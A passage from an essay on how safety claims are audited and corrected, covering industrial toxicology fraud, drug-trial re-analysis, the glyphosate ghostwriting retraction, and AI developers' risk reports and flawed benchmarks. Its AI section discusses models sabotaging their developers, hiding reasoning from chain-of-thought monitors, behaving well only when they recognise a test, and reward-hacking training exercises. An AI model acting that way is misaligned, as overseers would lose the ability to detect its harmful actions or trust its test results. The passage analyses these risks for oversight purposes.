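The overall crash rate can stay low even when a new model is dangerous. Suppose airliners crash once in 3 million flights, and a new model that makes 1% of all flights crashes 20 times as often. The overall rate would rise by only 19%, to about one crash in 2.5 million flights, which is still within Hart's range. The long-run record is therefore good evidence about the certification system as a whole, but weak evidence about a function that has just entered service.

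Periodic reviews also deserve some credit. Oroville's 2014 group considered the failure that later happened, but ruled it out because of bad information about the rock. The three cases are weak evidence of how often such reviews fail, because they are known for having failed. If a five-year review finds a corroded gate and the owner replaces it, there is no disaster and no public inquiry. Nobody has compared the number of these successes with the number of failures.

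The Oroville forensic team wanted to keep routine inspections and add occasional, much deeper reviews based on the complete design and construction records. These would cost more, but owners would not need to repeat them every year. For the MAX, the FAA set up a separate board of safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesigned flight controls. The UK Military Aviation Authority's guidance on safety cases, *MASSC*, now uses the Nimrod safety case as an example of what to avoid.

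## Drug and pesticide safety studies re-analysed, 1976–2026

Reviewers of drug and pesticide studies have usually had less access to the original records than reviewers of Oroville Dam, where the drilling logs that contradicted the official description of the rock were in the owner's files and some reviewers had copies. The company that wants to sell the product pays for the tests, and it or its contractor keeps the raw data: the daily notes on each animal or patient, the tissue slides and the individual measurements. Since 1976, inspectors, litigants and academics have sometimes obtained such records, and in several well-known cases the records did not support what the company or its laboratory had published.

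### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, ran animal tests of drugs, pesticides and other chemicals for the companies that made them. It was the largest laboratory of its kind in the United States and did an estimated 35% to 40% of the country's toxicology tests, according to Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), an article highly critical of the industry.

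In April 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA investigator, looked at a study of the painkiller naproxen by Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT). The results struck him as unrealistic, and the FDA began to investigate the laboratory. Monsanto, one of IBT's customers, acknowledges in its backgrounder *Testing fraud* (2005) that FDA inspectors found discrepancies between the raw data and IBT's reports on pesticides.

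Conditions at the laboratory help to explain the discrepancies. Mice regularly drowned in their feeding troughs, and their bodies decomposed so quickly that they seeped through the cage floors. IBT's staff wrote "TBD/TDA" in the raw data, which investigators later learned meant "too badly decomposed". Pathologists could not check these animals for tumours, and a regulator who read only the finished report could not tell how many had been lost.

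EPA then ordered an audit of every IBT study used to register a pesticide. Counts of the invalid studies differ. One widely repeated figure is 618 of 867, or 71%. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983) reported that EPA had found 801 IBT tests on 140 chemicals to be invalid, but that may be the number of tests the agency examined. Neither figure is a fair estimate for toxicology as a whole, because auditors went to IBT after finding signs of fraud. However, a wider FDA survey found similar problems at other companies, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*.

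Government decisions had relied on IBT's work for years. In November 1971 the laboratory finished its safety analysis of PCBs, industrial chemicals that Monsanto made. Two years later Monsanto described IBT's long-term animal studies as the most important data behind the government's decision to allow restricted use of PCBs to continue. The PCB analysis stood for about four and a half years before Gross opened the naproxen study. Monsanto also used IBT to test the weedkiller Roundup, which Monsanto introduced in 1974, according to ScienceAlert. The audit found some of those studies invalid, and Monsanto says it repeated them all.

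Other companies took longer to replace their studies. In July 1980 EPA told them to fill the gaps left by invalid IBT work, and said it would consider cancelling a pesticide's registration if all the data behind it were invalid. In July 1983, more than seven years after the discovery, the agency was still setting deadlines and threatening to suspend sales. While the companies repeated their tests, farmers and consumers kept using chemicals that nobody had properly tested. An immediate ban might have removed safe products, because missing data don't prove that a pesticide is harmful.

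The FDA responded to a federal investigation with a code of practice, Good Laboratory Practice, which became law in June 1979. The investigation led to criminal convictions in the early 1980s. The EPA set matching standards for pesticides and toxic substances on 1 November 1983 (EPA 1983). Under these rules, a laboratory must write a protocol before it starts a study, keep its raw data and have a separate quality assurance unit check the work.

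These rules make fabrication easier to detect, but only if someone visits the laboratory and compares the report with the records. EPA inspectors have visited few laboratories each year. The rules also barely address whether an experiment is sensitive enough to detect harm, so a laboratory can follow its protocol and keep complete records of a test that was unlikely to detect any.

The rules also did not guarantee a quick correction when regulators found misconduct. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* reported that the FDA twice ordered drug companies to repeat, re-analyse or audit many of the tests that Cetero, another contract laboratory, had done for them. Almost three years after the discovery, the FDA had the required submissions for only 53 drugs, though it said that most companies had met the deadlines. Its European counterpart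 had meanwhile taken seven Cetero-tested medicines off the market.

### Study 329

The raw data at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) were unreliable. In Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, outside researchers re-analysed the manufacturer's data and reached a different conclusion.

SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), paid for the trial. Doctors at 12 centres in the United States and Canada randomly assigned 275 depressed patients aged 12 to 18 to paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo. Treatment lasted eight weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The protocol's two main measures of success were the fall in each patient's score on the Hamilton scale, which rates the symptoms of depression, and the share of patients whose score improved by a set amount.

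Martin Keller and colleagues published the results in a leading child psychiatry journal in July 2001. They concluded that paroxetine was effective and generally well tolerated, although it had not clearly worked better than the placebo on either main measure. Their favourable results came from other measures, including some that were not in the protocol.

Adding measures afterwards makes a false success more likely. If a drug does nothing and each measure has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, the chance that at least one of ten independent measures looks favourable is about 40%. Measures of depression overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but a reader who sees only the favourable ones can't allow for this.

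Lawsuits made the data available. New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004 for concealing unfavourable results from trials in children, and the settlement required the company to publish reports of its trials. Joanna Le Noury and colleagues later obtained the data on individual patients. GSK also gave them remote access to the case report forms, on which doctors had recorded each patient's symptoms and side effects. The forms totalled about 77,000 pages, and the team managed to review those of 93 patients.

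*Restoring Study 329*, a re-analysis published in the *BMJ* in September 2015, returned to the measures in the trial's protocol and found no significant benefit on any of them. Hamilton depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, differences that chance could easily explain.

The results for harm changed more. Keller and colleagues had reported suicidal or self-injuring behaviour in 5 of the 93 patients on paroxetine, mostly under the heading "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues counted 11, far more than in the placebo group. Deciding whether a doctor's note describes suicidal behaviour takes judgement, and they knew that the trial was controversial. But they could cite the patients' forms as evidence, and they may have missed cases among the patients whose forms they did not read.

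Study 329 fared worse when re-analysed than the ten European drug trials that Siebert and colleagues checked. But Le Noury's team had picked it because people already distrusted it, so its result can't be used to estimate how often a typical trial would fail re-analysis.

Medical advice changed much sooner than the published record. In June 2003, just under two years after Keller and colleagues' paper, Britain's drug regulator advised doctors not to give paroxetine to depressed patients under 18. The regulator had by then seen data from several of GSK's trials. The re-analysis came 12 years after that advice, and the journal did not retract the original paper in response.

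### Chlorpyrifos and the studies Europe did not receive

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that farmers used widely on fruit and vegetables. In the 1990s its manufacturer paid a laboratory to dose pregnant rats with it and examine the brains and behaviour of their young. The laboratory reported no specific harm to the developing brain, and regulators in North America and Europe received the study.

Axel Mie, Christina Rudén and Philippe Grandjean obtained the data and published their re-analysis in 2018. They found a change in one of the brain measurements at every dose, including the lowest. The laboratory's summary had not reported this change.

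They also doubted that the experiment could have detected much harm. The dosing schedule had given the young rats too little chlorpyrifos while they were nursing. The laboratory had also tested lead, which is known to cause damage, as a positive control to show that its methods worked. It detected no effect of lead on behaviour, so its results can't provide much reassurance about chlorpyrifos. The change in the brain needs support from other studies because re-analysing many measurements can turn up a pattern by chance, but that objection doesn't apply to the failure to detect an effect of lead.

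No one had challenged the study in this way for about 20 years. Correction was quicker. In August 2019 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) said that it could not set any safe level of exposure, and in January 2020 the EU refused to renew the insecticide's approval. Besides the re-analysis, EFSA considered studies of exposed children and unresolved signs that the chemical might damage DNA.

Mie and Rudén then checked whether 35 studies of pesticides' effects on the developing brain, which companies had submitted to the EPA, had also been submitted to the EU. Nine (26%) had not. They judged that seven of the nine had affected or could have affected a regulatory decision. Companies have said that they met the EU's requirements at the time.

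This is a rare measurement of how often companies leave out evidence, and it was possible only because two regulators had asked for similar studies. It covers one type of test, so the rate may not apply to others. Even for that type, the rate is probably a minimum, because a study that a company gave to neither regulator would not be on either list.

### The ghostwritten glyphosate review

In April 2000 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a long review of research on Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. It listed Gary Williams of New York Medical College, Robert Kroes of the University of Utrecht and Ian Munro of a Canadian consultancy as its authors. They concluded that Roundup, in its existing or expected uses, "does not pose a health risk to humans".

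Lawsuits by people who blamed Roundup for their non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of blood cancers, made internal Monsanto emails public in 2017. The New Lede's *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* describes a message from May 2000 in which a Monsanto official thanked seven employees for three years of work, including "writing". In 2015 Monsanto scientist William Heydens proposed a cheaper way to produce another paper. Monsanto would write it, and outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

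Two employees wrote those messages 15 years apart, and neither was writing for the public, so together they are strong evidence, though they don't show who drafted which passage. The review thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions" to estimates of exposure and for discussions. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says this was adequate disclosure, but few readers would take it to mean the company had written the text.

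The review remained in the journal for eight years without a warning. In 2018 other glyphosate papers by Williams were corrected because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Nobody asked the journal to retract the 2000 review until 25 July 2025, when Alexander Kaurov, of Victoria University of Wellington, and the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes wrote to the editors. Martin van den Berg, the co-editor who handled the case, said that he had received no earlier complaint and that the journal could have acted as early as 2017.

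The detection lag was about 17 years because only the people involved knew who had written the review. The correction lag was about eight years, of which the journal needed only four months. A court had made the evidence public, but no system existed to pass it on to the editor. The notice appeared in late November 2025, and its critics give the date as the 29th.

### How far the review spread

Retraction Watch gives 614 citations for the retracted glyphosate safety review, from one database. *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, a collection of experts' comments from the Science Media Centre, includes a count of 1,311. Citation databases cover different publications, which probably explains most of the gap. Either count makes the review highly influential by academic standards. Kaurov and Oreskes put it in the top 0.1% of academic work on glyphosate by citations in their Undark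 opinion article, *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025).

Most papers and some official documents that cited the review did not mention the doubts about its authorship. Health New Zealand's 2024 guidelines for public health officers cited it to support a statement about glyphosate's low short-term toxicity, seven years after the emails became public. Wikipedia's editors defended citing it partly because the journal had not retracted it. The review seemed more reliable with each year that it went uncorrected, although nobody had re-checked it.

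Citations are a poor measure of the review's effect on regulation. At least one EPA assessment cites it, but an EPA spokesman told The New Lede that the agency had never relied on it for its conclusions. A regulator that has the original toxicology studies has little need for a summary of them. The review is more likely to have influenced health officials, Wikipedia readers and farmers, who do not have those studies.

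### Why the journal retracted it

Van den Berg gave several reasons in his notice. Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write the review without being named as authors, and the named authors may have received undisclosed payments from the company. The review's conclusions on cancer also relied only on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term studies existed. He wrote that he had lost confidence in the results, but he took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

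In July 2026, 66 researchers demanded that the journal reverse the retraction. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argued that the notice identified no scientific error and that retracting a sound paper amounts to censorship. They first submitted the article to the journal that retracted the paper, but refused to shorten it. A second journal accepted it in March, and they blame that journal's publisher for the delay that followed. *EXCLI Journal* published it on 14 July.

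They are right that the editor did not show the conclusion to be wrong. But they acknowledge that the publishing guidelines he followed allow a retraction without proof of fraud if an editor loses confidence in a paper. Authorship also matters more in a review than in some other kinds of work. Anyone with the right training could repeat the bomb designers' calculation about the atmosphere, whoever wrote it. Readers of a review have to trust its authors' judgement about which studies to include and how much weight to give each one.

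Borgert and colleagues have a good answer to the charge that the missing studies show bias. The studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so the company could not hand them over, and the review disclosed the limitation. But its authors knew that they had seen only part of the evidence, so they had less reason to write so confidently that Roundup posed no risk.

Their best argument is that later reviewers did see those studies and reached similar conclusions. But some of those later reviews are also in dispute. One is a 2015 paper by Helmut Greim and colleagues, which reviewed 14 long-term rodent studies and found no sign that glyphosate caused cancer. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reported that the publisher Taylor & Francis was investigating that paper and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland.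 In the 2015 email, Heydens had suggested Greim, Kier and Kirkland as possible listed authors for a paper Monsanto would write.

Kirkland and Greim stand by their papers. Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote his, and Bayer points out that Greim's listed a Monsanto employee as a co-author. Greim also signed the article demanding the reversal, as did the editor of the journal that published both papers. Assessments by regulators in the United States, Europe and elsewhere are better support, because the regulators had access to the underlying studies and did not depend on either paper.

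Borgert and colleagues also cite two earlier inquiries. In 2017 New York Medical College found no evidence that Williams had broken its rule against signing ghostwritten papers. The same year, EFSA said ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment of glyphosate and that its reviewers had understood Monsanto's role from the declaration. EFSA's statement is a good reason to think the review did not mislead EFSA, but it doesn't show that other readers understood who had written it.

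Some of their complaints are about procedure. The editor apparently did not contact the Monsanto scientists named in the acknowledgements, who might have explained what they did. Kroes had died in 2006 and Munro in 2011, so neither could defend himself, and Williams did not reply. But Kroes and Munro could not have responded even if the paper had been retracted as soon as the emails came out.

Each side accuses the other of bias. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which Borgert and colleagues link to lawsuits against industry, paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's research. Ten of the 66 signatories declared that in the previous five years they had done work connected with glyphosate or with parties that have an interest in it. Borgert has consulted for Monsanto and Bayer. In Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026), he said Monsanto had no part in the article, and that he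 hoped Bayer or somebody else would cover a publication fee of more than $6,400. Asked whether Monsanto had ghostwritten the review, he said the answer depended on context and that authorship standards had changed since 2000.

On 27 July 2026 Borgert and colleagues published a corrigendum that removed one reference, a Retraction Watch article they had credited to Mike Mozart, the photographer whose picture illustrated it. None of their arguments changed. Van den Berg had told Retraction Watch in June that the journal would not reverse its decision.

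### Whether glyphosate causes cancer

The emails show that the review's authorship was misleading, but they contain no evidence about glyphosate's effect on the body. Oliver Jones, a chemist at RMIT University in Melbourne, told the Science Media Centre that ambiguous authorship does not make results wrong. Ian Shaw, a toxicologist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, thought someone unbiased should review the data again before anyone could say whether the authors were right.

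The main official disagreement began in 2015, when the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC considers whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators consider whether it is likely to do so at the doses people receive. A substance can therefore be on IARC's list and still pass a regulator's test. In his own review of the evidence, Shaw judged glyphosate a likely human carcinogen, but thought the amount in food negligible and the risk to farm workers significantly greater.

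EPA's 2017 assessment of glyphosate found no risks of concern, including cancer, from food, drinking water or home use. A federal appeals court later ordered the agency to reconsider its conclusion that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. On 25 August 2026 EPA asked for comments on a list of the research it had found, including work published since 2017 (National Law Review, *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment*, 2026). In September it agreed to exchange scientific information with the US health department but kept sole authority over the decision (National Law Review, *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review*, 2026). EPA had planned to finish its new assessment in late 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Bayer Clears Major Roundup Hurdle, but a New Study Raises Cancer Link* now puts the agency's ruling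 in early 2027.

In November 2026 the National Institutes of Health released new reviews of existing research on glyphosate weedkillers. The reviews found a positive but inconsistent association with some blood cancers, particularly non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and their authors said they could not rule out a link. In *Does the most widely used herbicide on the planet cause human cancer?*, the journalist Balter considers the human and animal evidence consistent, but notes that most of the reviews had not yet been peer reviewed. Health Nerd (2026) replies in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* that the reviews contain no new data and that the existing data don't support much of a link.

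European regulators have not adopted IARC's view. The EU's chemicals agency proposed no change to glyphosate's classification in 2022, and the EU renewed the weedkiller's approval for ten years in 2023. None of these regulators has changed its conclusion because of the retraction.

Access to data has not ended the dispute over glyphosate. A very large study of agricultural workers found no association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Another team re-analysed that study's data together with data from other studies and reported a "compelling link". Balter spoke at length with both teams and still found the evidence ambiguous. Re-analysis can expose a hidden result, as it did in Study 329, but two teams with the same records may still disagree about which studies to combine and which exposures to compare.

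### Opening the files

| | IBT's PCB analysis | Study 329 | Chlorpyrifos rat study | Glyphosate review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flaw** | Unreliable animal data | Benefit overstated, harm undercounted | Effect on the brain not reported | Authorship concealed |
| **Trigger** | Government inspector | Regulator's review | Outside researchers | Lawsuit |
| **Detection lag** | 4½ years | About 2 years | About 20 years | About 17 years |
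| **Correction lag** | More than 7 years for IBT's pesticide studies | 12 years to the re-analysis, none for UK medical advice | Under a year | About 8 years |

In all four cases, someone had to see records that the public could not, and companies rarely volunteered them. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, told AFP that ghostwritten papers are very hard to find without going deep into litigation. But a lawsuit requires an injured person and a lawyer who expects to win, so it is a poor way to check products whose harms are slow to appear or hard to trace.

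The EU has since made some of these records routinely public. In October 2016 EMA began publishing the clinical study reports that companies submit with applications for new drugs. It suspended most of this work in 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in 2023. A separate regulation, in force since January 2022, requires companies to post summaries of their trials' results in a public database, and the full reports once a drug is approved.

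A clinical study report can run to thousands of pages, but the published version doesn't include a usable file of each patient's data. Companies can also ask EMA to black out commercially confidential passages, as AI developers black out parts of their risk reports. An outsider can use a clinical study report to check whether the researchers changed their measures of success, which would have exposed one of the main problems with Study 329. Le Noury and colleagues also needed the doctors' forms to recount the suicidal patients.

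For pesticides, the change followed a dispute over glyphosate. EFSA had refused to release parts of the unpublished cancer studies, and in March 2019 an EU court overturned that refusal. Since March 2021 companies have had to notify EFSA when they commission a study for an application, and EFSA publishes the studies they submit. Notification matters most for studies with unwelcome results, because EFSA can see when a company has left a study out of its application and ask for it. The rule does not apply to older studies, such as the nine that Mie and Rudén identified.

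Evidence that these rules have led to more re-analysis is weak. After EMA had begun publishing reports, Siebert and colleagues still found few re-analyses and had trouble obtaining data themselves. Nobody appears to have made a comparable count for the years before EMA began publishing. Nobody seems to have counted re-analyses of pesticide studies for any period, but the EU's register of new studies would now let anyone repeat Mie and Rudén's comparison without waiting for a second regulator to ask for the same tests.

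## AI safety reports and the tests behind them, 2019–2026

AI developers test their own products and keep most of the records, as drug and pesticide companies do, but their safety documents are much newer. In 2019 researchers proposed the model card, a short document in which the developer of an AI model lists its intended uses, test results and known limits. They modelled it on the warning labels on food and electronics, according to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026). Every major developer now publishes model cards. Each developer decides what to include, and no independent auditor checks the cards.

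### From model cards to risk reports

A system card reports tests for dangerous abilities, describes the model's safeguards and gives the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported in its card for GPT-5 that more than 400 outside experts had spent over 5,000 hours in total testing the model, or roughly 12 hours each.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through a more recent OpenAI card section by section, covering biological and cyber threats, AI self-improvement, the models' use inside OpenAI, and their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). He skips many unsurprising passages that OpenAI has to include in case something goes wrong.

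In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced a report with a broader scope than its system cards, which each cover a model at its release. The *Risk Report* (2026) covers all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its staff use, along with the company's security and safeguards, and gives an overall rating for each of four dangers. It was the first under version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks, and Anthropic planned to publish a new one every three to six months.

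| Danger | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Very low |
| A model helps individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| A model helps better-resourced groups make new ones | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

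Ratings in words avoid the false precision of WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study, though they are harder to test. Critics could check that study's estimate for control rods against a real failure in Germany, but nobody can check a rating of "very low" this way.

### How a test score becomes a safety claim

A developer usually starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Its staff use the score to judge what the model can do and whether it could cause a particular kind of harm. They then consider whether the safeguards would prevent that harm.

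Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sorts its models into tiers by capability, and a model's tier determines which controls must be in place before OpenAI can develop it further or release it, according to Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026). If a benchmark understates a model's capability, OpenAI may put it in too low a tier and apply weaker controls than the model needs.

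Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published on 7 April 2026, assesses the risk of sabotage by Claude Mythos Preview, a model then available only to Anthropic's staff and a small group of customers. Anthropic argued that the model would cause harm only if it attempted something harmful and succeeded. It assessed these two conditions separately and judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

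This works like an "and" gate in a fault tree, which gives less protection if both parts can fail for the same reason. Both assessments rely partly on tests of how well the model can act covertly, for example by keeping a secret, although Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as often independent. If those tests understate that ability, testers may have missed a harmful tendency and monitors may miss the harmful action.

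Anthropic also argued from experience with its earlier models, which had shown no sign of dangerous goals in heavy use. It judged that it had developed Mythos Preview in a similar enough way to expect the same. It gave this argument less weight than before because capability had increased more than it had between previous releases. The 737 MAX case supports that caution, because reviewers looked mainly at what had changed and lost track of how the whole aircraft would behave.

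### Chain of thought and evaluation awareness

Most AI models work through a problem in readable text before they answer or act. Safety teams can read this text, called the chain of thought, to check what a model is doing and why.

Monitoring the chain of thought works best if a model can't carry out a complicated plan without writing it down. In February Anthropic gave limited "opaque reasoning" (reasoning that leaves no readable trace) as one reason for thinking sabotage unlikely. That argument fails if the text does not reflect how the model reached its answer, or if the model can do the hard reasoning without text.

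OpenAI's announcement of its Astra model in September 2026 caused a dispute. Reports suggested that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that improves performance and lowers cost but moves some of the reasoning into internal calculations with no readable output. Rediff reported that several researchers, including Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, objected that this makes the model harder to monitor.

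Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Suppose a model never does anything harmful when it recognises a test, but does in 1 of every 100 other tasks. A set of 300 tests would have a 95% chance of exposing the behaviour at least once if the model recognised none of them, but a 26% chance if it recognised nine in ten.

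Anthropic acknowledges that a model could in principle go months without noticeable misbehaviour, even after public release, because it could not risk getting caught. It considers this very unlikely for Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, because it believes they are so poor at acting covertly that they would have left warning signs. That belief rests partly on other tests, which a sufficiently capable model could also recognise as tests.

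### What an outsider cannot repeat

Anyone who doubts a system card can test the public model, but the developer may have tested a different version. For example, the February risk report covers a variant of Claude Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests. Outsiders also can't observe how a company's staff use a model. If a developer retires a model without publishing its weights, outsiders can no longer test it.

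Training records are even harder to obtain. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked its training exercises for any that might reward cheating or seeking power. It fixed many faulty exercises but missed others. It did not measure how effective the check was, and outsiders would need the exercises to do so.

Anthropic blacked out parts of the published report, including some of its argument based on experience with earlier models. It said that some passages could help people misuse the model and that others were commercially sensitive. Its technical staff can read the full text, and it promised to give some external reviewers access.

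Benchmark developers often keep their tasks secret as well, because AI models learn from public text and a model that has seen the answers will score too well. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose. The AI Downside reports that ten major developers scored a mean of 37 out of 100 in 2023, and that none earned a point for disclosing the copyright or licence status of its training data. That result is three years old and predates Anthropic's risk reports. Disclosure is also a limited measure, since a company can publish a wrong test score.

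### Corrections by changelog

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April and revised it the next day. It lists corrections in a dated changelog at the front of the document. It removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that had come from Claude Opus 4.6. It also corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report.

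On 10 April Anthropic revised the risk update. It added page numbers and replaced a reference to one specific evaluation with "our evaluations". It also clarified that some statements about risk covered only failures similar to those it had seen in Mythos Preview, not everything that might go wrong with future models. Finally, it made clear that red-teamers had attacked only one key component of the system that monitors training.

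The change to the red-teaming passage matters most, because readers of the first version could have thought that the whole monitoring system had survived an attack. Anthropic corrected the passage within three days, far faster than the corrections in aviation or medicine. But the changelog doesn't include the old wording or the reason for the change, so readers need the first version to judge how much the claim shifted. The changelog also reaches only people who reopen the file, whereas in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its staff to send its criticism of WASH-1400 to every known recipient of the study.

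### SWE-bench Verified

Companies often use the same benchmarks, so an error in one benchmark can affect many published claims. In 2026 auditors found serious errors in three widely used benchmarks and in METR's method for comparing models. All four measure capability and don't show whether a model is safe, but a developer may use them to argue that it cannot yet do something dangerous.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a bug report and changes the code, which must then pass tests that the model cannot see. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, had many faulty tests, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of the original problems and published 500 of them in August 2024.

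Progress later slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. It chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. Another team checked any fault the engineers reported.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem did not mention. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that was not part of the problem.

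The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI had audited the problems that models often failed, and overly strict tests turn up among those. Tests that let wrong answers pass would mostly be among the problems that models appeared to solve.

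Another flaw raised the scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about 6 percentage points. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that was not in the problem description. The model's chain of thought included information about the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about SWE-bench Verified, with 15 turns for each problem. All three could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks, which shows that they had seen part of the benchmark in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro to other developers.

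### SWE-bench Pro

Later in 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the code and inspected the tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the total. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the total. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

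Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. Comparing the two lists by capture-recapture would not show what the filter had missed, because both reviews left out the same tasks.

The leading model scored 80.3%, so the 30% of tasks that were broken cannot all have been impossible to pass. Even if it passed every sound task, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, explain some of these passes. But on the engineers' figures, a model that passed every sound task and every task with lenient tests would score only 75%, so the leading model must also have passed tasks with other faults, such as missing or misleading instructions. It may have guessed well, or its training data may have included the original fix.

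Both audits matter for safety because OpenAI tracks software engineering ability under its Preparedness Framework and uses benchmark results in deployment decisions. OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. It did not identify, in either audit, any past decision that had depended on the faulty scores.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed it with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to some of the problems.

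On 11 May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the set, and Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the corrections raised scores across models but left their ranking similar. If every error had caused the scoring program to reject a correct answer, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 58% on the old version. Outside mathematicians had little chance to notice the errors because only 12 of the 338 remaining problems are public.

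Epoch AI presents FrontierMath as a measure of mathematical ability and does not link it to any safety decision. But errors in benchmarks can reach system cards indirectly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use their own versions of it in system cards. If such an index includes a faulty benchmark, readers may not realise that the overall score depends on it.

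### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a mistake in its statistics. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model should complete half the time. Task length here means how long a skilled person would need, whatever time the model takes. METR fits a curve to each model's results on about 230 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The curve in METR (2026) is equivalent to

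p / (1 − p) = (h / t)<sup>β</sup>

Here p is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation included a term that penalised steep slopes, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. This made strong models look better. METR has few tasks long enough to show where these models' success falls to 50%, so the estimate of that point depends heavily on the slope. If a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, a curve with a slope of 1 reaches 50% at 8 hours, while one with a slope of 0.9 reaches it at 9.3 hours, 17% longer.

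Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR (2026). METR recorded the correction in one line on its page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and published a full explanation 17 days later. It did not say who found the mistake or when it began. METR (2026) dates the original time-horizon data to March 2025, so the mistake affected published results for at most about a year.

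Other uncertainties are larger than this mistake. METR's corrected time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but leaving out the public tasks reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success also lowers the 12-hour estimate, to 9 hours. The estimate falls even though this change can only improve the model's results, because the fitted curve can then drop more steeply. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

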